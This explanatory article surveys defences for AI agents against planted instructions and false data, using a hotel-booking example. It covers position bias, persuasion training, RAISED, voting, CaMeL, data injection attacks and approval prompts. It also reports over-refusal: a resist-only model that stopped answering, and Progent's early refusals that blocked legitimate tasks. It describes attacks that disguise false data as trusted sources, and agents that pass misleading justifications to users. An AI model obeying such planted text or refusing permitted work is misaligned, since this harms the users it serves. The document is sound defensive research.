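Tree attention lets each option attend to the question but not to the other options, and gives all options the same starting position. The model then compares the options in a final step that attends to the question and all of them. With training, tree attention removed the effect of option order without lowering average accuracy.

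Correcting for a model's general preference for certain positions did not help. One such correction left the gap between average and worst-case accuracy unchanged, and another widened it to 12.5 points. Liu and colleagues conclude that the effect of order mostly varies from question to question, so a single correction per position cannot fix it.

Small effects of order also add up over a task. On web tasks, the most stable of ten existing models kept 88.8% of its average success rate in the worst case at the first step, but only 53.8% by the fifth. Tree attention could therefore help when the hotel agent chooses from a list of rooms. It is less clearly suited to the evidence about one room, because the terms and the notice are longer than answer options and contradict each other.

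Reasoning before answering also reduces the effect of order, but requires the model to generate more text. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the correct option of multiple-choice questions in each position from A to D and measured the largest difference in accuracy between positions. Asking the model to think step by step reduced this difference from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B and from 8.1 to 1.5 for DeepSeek V4, but left it at 3.6 for GPT-5.2. They describe models trained for long reasoning as nearly immune to position bias.

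That description is too broad for agents. The questions contained no conflicting documents. In Vashagh's experiment, recent models changed their choice of company when the same three reports arrived in a different order. Reasoning did little to protect models from the false research summaries that Davidson and colleagues used.

Order-blind methods also cause problems for agents, because the order of events can matter. If the hotel agent reloads the booking terms after they have changed, its context contains two versions of the page, and a model that ignores order cannot determine which is current unless the text includes the time. PINE would also increase the computation needed for long tasks. Each new page changes how the model represents the earlier ones, so a program like Codex could no longer reuse its earlier computation.

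### Training models to resist and accept

A model that believes a false notice in every order needs better judgement about what to believe. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tried to train this judgement. They had two small models debate trivia questions, with several alternative replies at each turn, so that every question produced a branching tree of conversations. They scored each reply by its own answer and by where it led:

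score of a reply = 1 if its answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all replies that follow it directly

Suppose one reply keeps a right answer and leads to three further replies, two of which are right and end the conversation. That reply scores 3, while an alternative that gives in to a wrong answer and ends the conversation scores 0. Training teaches the model to prefer the higher-scoring reply. When the other speaker is right, the same scoring favours accepting their answer.

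The researchers trained one version of each model on examples of resisting, one on examples of accepting, and one on equal numbers of both. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B. The first column comes from a separate test in which an adversary argues for a falsehood over several turns, so a lower rate is better.

| Training | Adopts the falsehood | Keeps a right answer | Accepts a correction | Average of the last two |
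|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 60.8% | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
| Accepting only | 85.8% | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 15.1% | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Both | 22.7% | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

The model trained to resist adopted falsehoods least often, but it also accepted few corrections, and in some training runs it refused to answer questions at all. Balanced training gave up a little resistance to falsehoods but made the model better at both keeping right answers and accepting corrections.

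It also made debates less dependent on who spoke first. When the original 70B model debated an 8B model, their average final accuracy was about 75% if the smaller model spoke first and 69% if the larger one did. With a balanced 70B model, the figures were about 75% and 73%.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues could predict with about 96% accuracy whether a balanced 8B model would change its answer, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. The trained model adopted whichever answer seemed more plausible from what it already knew. This works for trivia, where a model may recognise an answer it could not recall, but it is little use to the hotel agent in deciding whether a particular hotel changed its refund policy this morning.

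RAISED, a 2026 method from Dhouib and colleagues, trains agents to strike a similar balance. A frozen copy of the model invents small tool-use tasks, many of which require it to act on legitimate guidance in a tool output. It solves them and then writes hostile text to plant in the outputs. A second copy sees the tasks with and without the hostile text, and in both cases learns to match the next-word probabilities the frozen copy produced without it. Because the legitimate guidance stays in place, the second copy cannot succeed by ignoring all tool outputs.

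On Gemma, RAISED lowered the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.5% to 1.0%, while the share of tasks the model completed when not under attack fell only from 84.5% to 83.5%. On AgentDyn, where agents must follow some instructions in tool outputs, the model completed 60.0% of tasks with RAISED, close to the original 61.7%. SecAlign++, an earlier training method, stopped about as many attacks on AgentDyn, but the model completed only 45.6% of tasks with it.

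These tests counted unwanted actions, such as tool calls and disclosures, so they do not show how RAISED would affect an agent's response to a true or false refund notice. The attacks were also fixed in advance. *ROPE* (2026) reports that many attacks still get past several published defences in tests where attackers adapt their text to the defence.

### One vote per document

A program can also limit each document's influence by having the model answer from each one in a separate context and then counting the answers. Suppose the hotel agent has ten pages that mention refunds at the same hotel, and one of them is false. The model reads each page alone and reports whether the booking is refundable. If it reads every page correctly, the true answer wins nine votes to one.

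The false page cannot change how the model reads the other nine, however confidently or well it is written. Its position doesn't matter either, because the order of the answers doesn't affect the count. But a fixed rule has to do the counting, because if another model reads all ten answers together, planted text copied into one of them could influence the result.

The guarantee ends when false documents can outvote true ones. If an attacker controls k of n pages and all the others support the true answer, the true answer wins as long as

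n − k > k

With ten pages, the true answer wins against four false pages, ties with five and loses to six. The real margin is often smaller because many pages don't mention refunds. If three genuine pages mention them and six don't, one false page loses by three votes to one, but replacing three of those six with false pages would make the false answer win by four votes to three. Each genuine page the model misreads narrows the margin further.

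Voting also handles late updates poorly. If the hotel really did change its terms this morning, nine pages may still describe the old policy and outvote the correct notice nine to one. An attacker can also sway the vote by publishing the same claim on several sites. Similarly, in tests by Chen and colleagues, planting extra pages made Gemini 3 Flash recommend the attacker's product more often. The program would have to count pages that copy each other as one source and let a recent official page override older ones.

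When only the terms and the notice are relevant, the vote is a tie. The agent can treat a tie as a reason to check, but voting can't settle it. Voting also fails when the answer depends on combining pages, for example if one gives the cancellation deadline and another the time zone. Ten pages require ten model calls, though the program can run them at the same time.

### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

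Some defences limit what planted text can affect even when it misleads a model. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and others, divides the work between two models. The main model receives the user's request but not the untrusted pages, and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the pages and returns values for the program to use, but cannot call tools.

For the hotel task, the program might look up each room's terms, use the second model to check whether the booking is refundable, and book the cheapest room that passes. A command in the guest comments to book the rival hotel cannot add a step to this program. But if the second model reads the false notice and returns "not refundable", the program follows its original steps and moves on to another hotel.

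CaMeL can therefore also label data by source, and rules limit how the program may use data with each label. For example, a rule might prevent a guest comment from affecting a payment. Fides, a related design covered in the survey by Wang and colleagues, uses labels to prevent untrusted data from triggering sensitive actions.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) showed why the labels matter. In an agent data injection attack, the agent mistakes an attacker's text for trustworthy data, such as the name of a message's sender. The agent still carries out the user's task, but with false information. The researchers compared 108 such attacks with 935 planted instructions, using GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo tasks.

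Planted instructions succeeded in 0.2% of cases with no added defence, and in at most 0.7% with any defence. GPT-5.2 already resisted them, so the low rates are little evidence of how well the defences work. False data succeeded much more often.

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of false data |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its own training | 49.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
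| AlignmentCheck | A model checks whether actions fit the user's task | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | One part of the agent plans and another carries out the plan | 40.7% |
| CaMeL without labels | The planning model never reads untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL with labels | Rules also limit where untrusted data may go | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules limit which tool calls the agent may make | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | Labels also follow indirect influence | 0.0% |

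Prompt Guard 2 detected 34.9% of the planted instructions but none of the false data. AlignmentCheck had little to flag because the agent's actions still fitted the user's request. The ordinary labelled version of CaMeL performed worse than its design should allow. Choi and colleagues traced the problem to a programming error that removed labels when the second model extracted values, and reported it to CaMeL's developers.

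Strict CaMeL also tracks cases in which untrusted data decides whether a step happens. The refund notice would work this way, by determining which hotel the program books. But most useful information also affects what an agent does next. With strict CaMeL, the agent completed 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% when undefended. With Progent, it completed 81.4%, but more than a fifth of the attacks got through.

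The attacks in this study disguised false data as data from a trusted source, whereas the hotel notice is an ordinary false statement posted where guests can write. A correct label would identify it as a guest comment, and a rule could then require the agent to confirm any such claim on the official terms page before acting on it. This would catch the false notice without discarding the true one, provided the official page is up to date.

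### Asking the user

An agent can ask the user for approval before steps that are costly or hard to reverse, such as paying for a room. The user can then stop a mistake, but only if the request contains enough information for them to recognise it.

Choi and colleagues attacked three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, which by default ask for approval before running a command. The agents did ask, but the reasons they gave the user relied on the same false data that had misled them, so the harmful step looked justified. The researchers judge from these demonstrations that users are likely to approve, but they did not measure how often users do.

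Automatic warnings may not help much either. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 false-data attacks to a human, but identified the planted data as the reason in only one case. The other 13 warnings gave unrelated reasons that could have misled the reviewer.

A useful request for approval would therefore show the evidence as well as the agent's conclusion. If the hotel agent reports only that the first hotel no longer gives refunds and asks to book another, the user will probably agree. If the agent adds that this claim comes from a guest's comment and that the official terms include a refund, the user can see the conflict and call the hotel.

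Each question also takes time and makes the agent less autonomous. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 10 of 41 papers on defences rely on people to write rules or approve steps. Wang and colleagues consider it an open problem how many interruptions users will accept and how well they can write such rules.

### Lost tasks and extra computation

According to the same survey, 34 of the 41 papers propose defences that cannot handle context-dependent tasks, in which the right action depends on what the agent reads. The usual benchmarks mostly lack such tasks, so their results don't show this weakness.

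Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI from tasks that depend on context. In one type, the user gives a condition, such as booking a room only if it is refundable, and planted text misleads the agent about whether the condition is met. They tested eight defences on GPT-4o mini. Some, including Progent, stopped almost all attacks that tried to make the agent call the wrong tool. None helped much against false facts that changed the outcome of a condition, because the agent was allowed to make the resulting tool call.

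Progent also completed less than 30% of the ordinary tasks in this test, compared with the 81.4% that Choi and colleagues measured on AgentDojo tasks. The two studies used different models, so the type of task may not explain the whole difference. Wang and colleagues attribute Progent's low score to its early refusals, which blocked legitimate instructions along with hostile ones.

Early refusal can even make a defence look efficient. The table compares running costs with those of the undefended agent.

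| Defence | Time | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the user's request | 105% | 107% |
| Progent | 79% | 104% |
| Melon | 192% | 213% |
| Task Shield | 311% | 178% |

Progent took less time partly because it stopped work on tasks it should have finished. Task Shield checks whether each action serves the user's request, and Melon also checks the agent's actions. Both took two to three times as long because they make extra model calls.

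Whether a defence is worth its drawbacks depends on how often attacks occur and how much damage they do. At the rates for GPT-5.2, strict CaMeL would leave about 500 more tasks unfinished in every 1,000. If an agent met a false-data attack in 1 of every 1,000 tasks, strict CaMeL would prevent about 0.5 successful attacks per 1,000 tasks, or one for roughly every 1,000 additional unfinished tasks. If attacks occurred in 1 of every 10 tasks, it would prevent one for about every 10 additional unfinished tasks.

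Even the second ratio may be too high for choosing a hotel, since a wrong booking costs the user perhaps a few hundred euros, but it could be acceptable for transferring a company's money. A developer can also apply strict rules only to the steps that matter most. The hotel agent could then compare pages freely but would have to reload the official terms before it pays.
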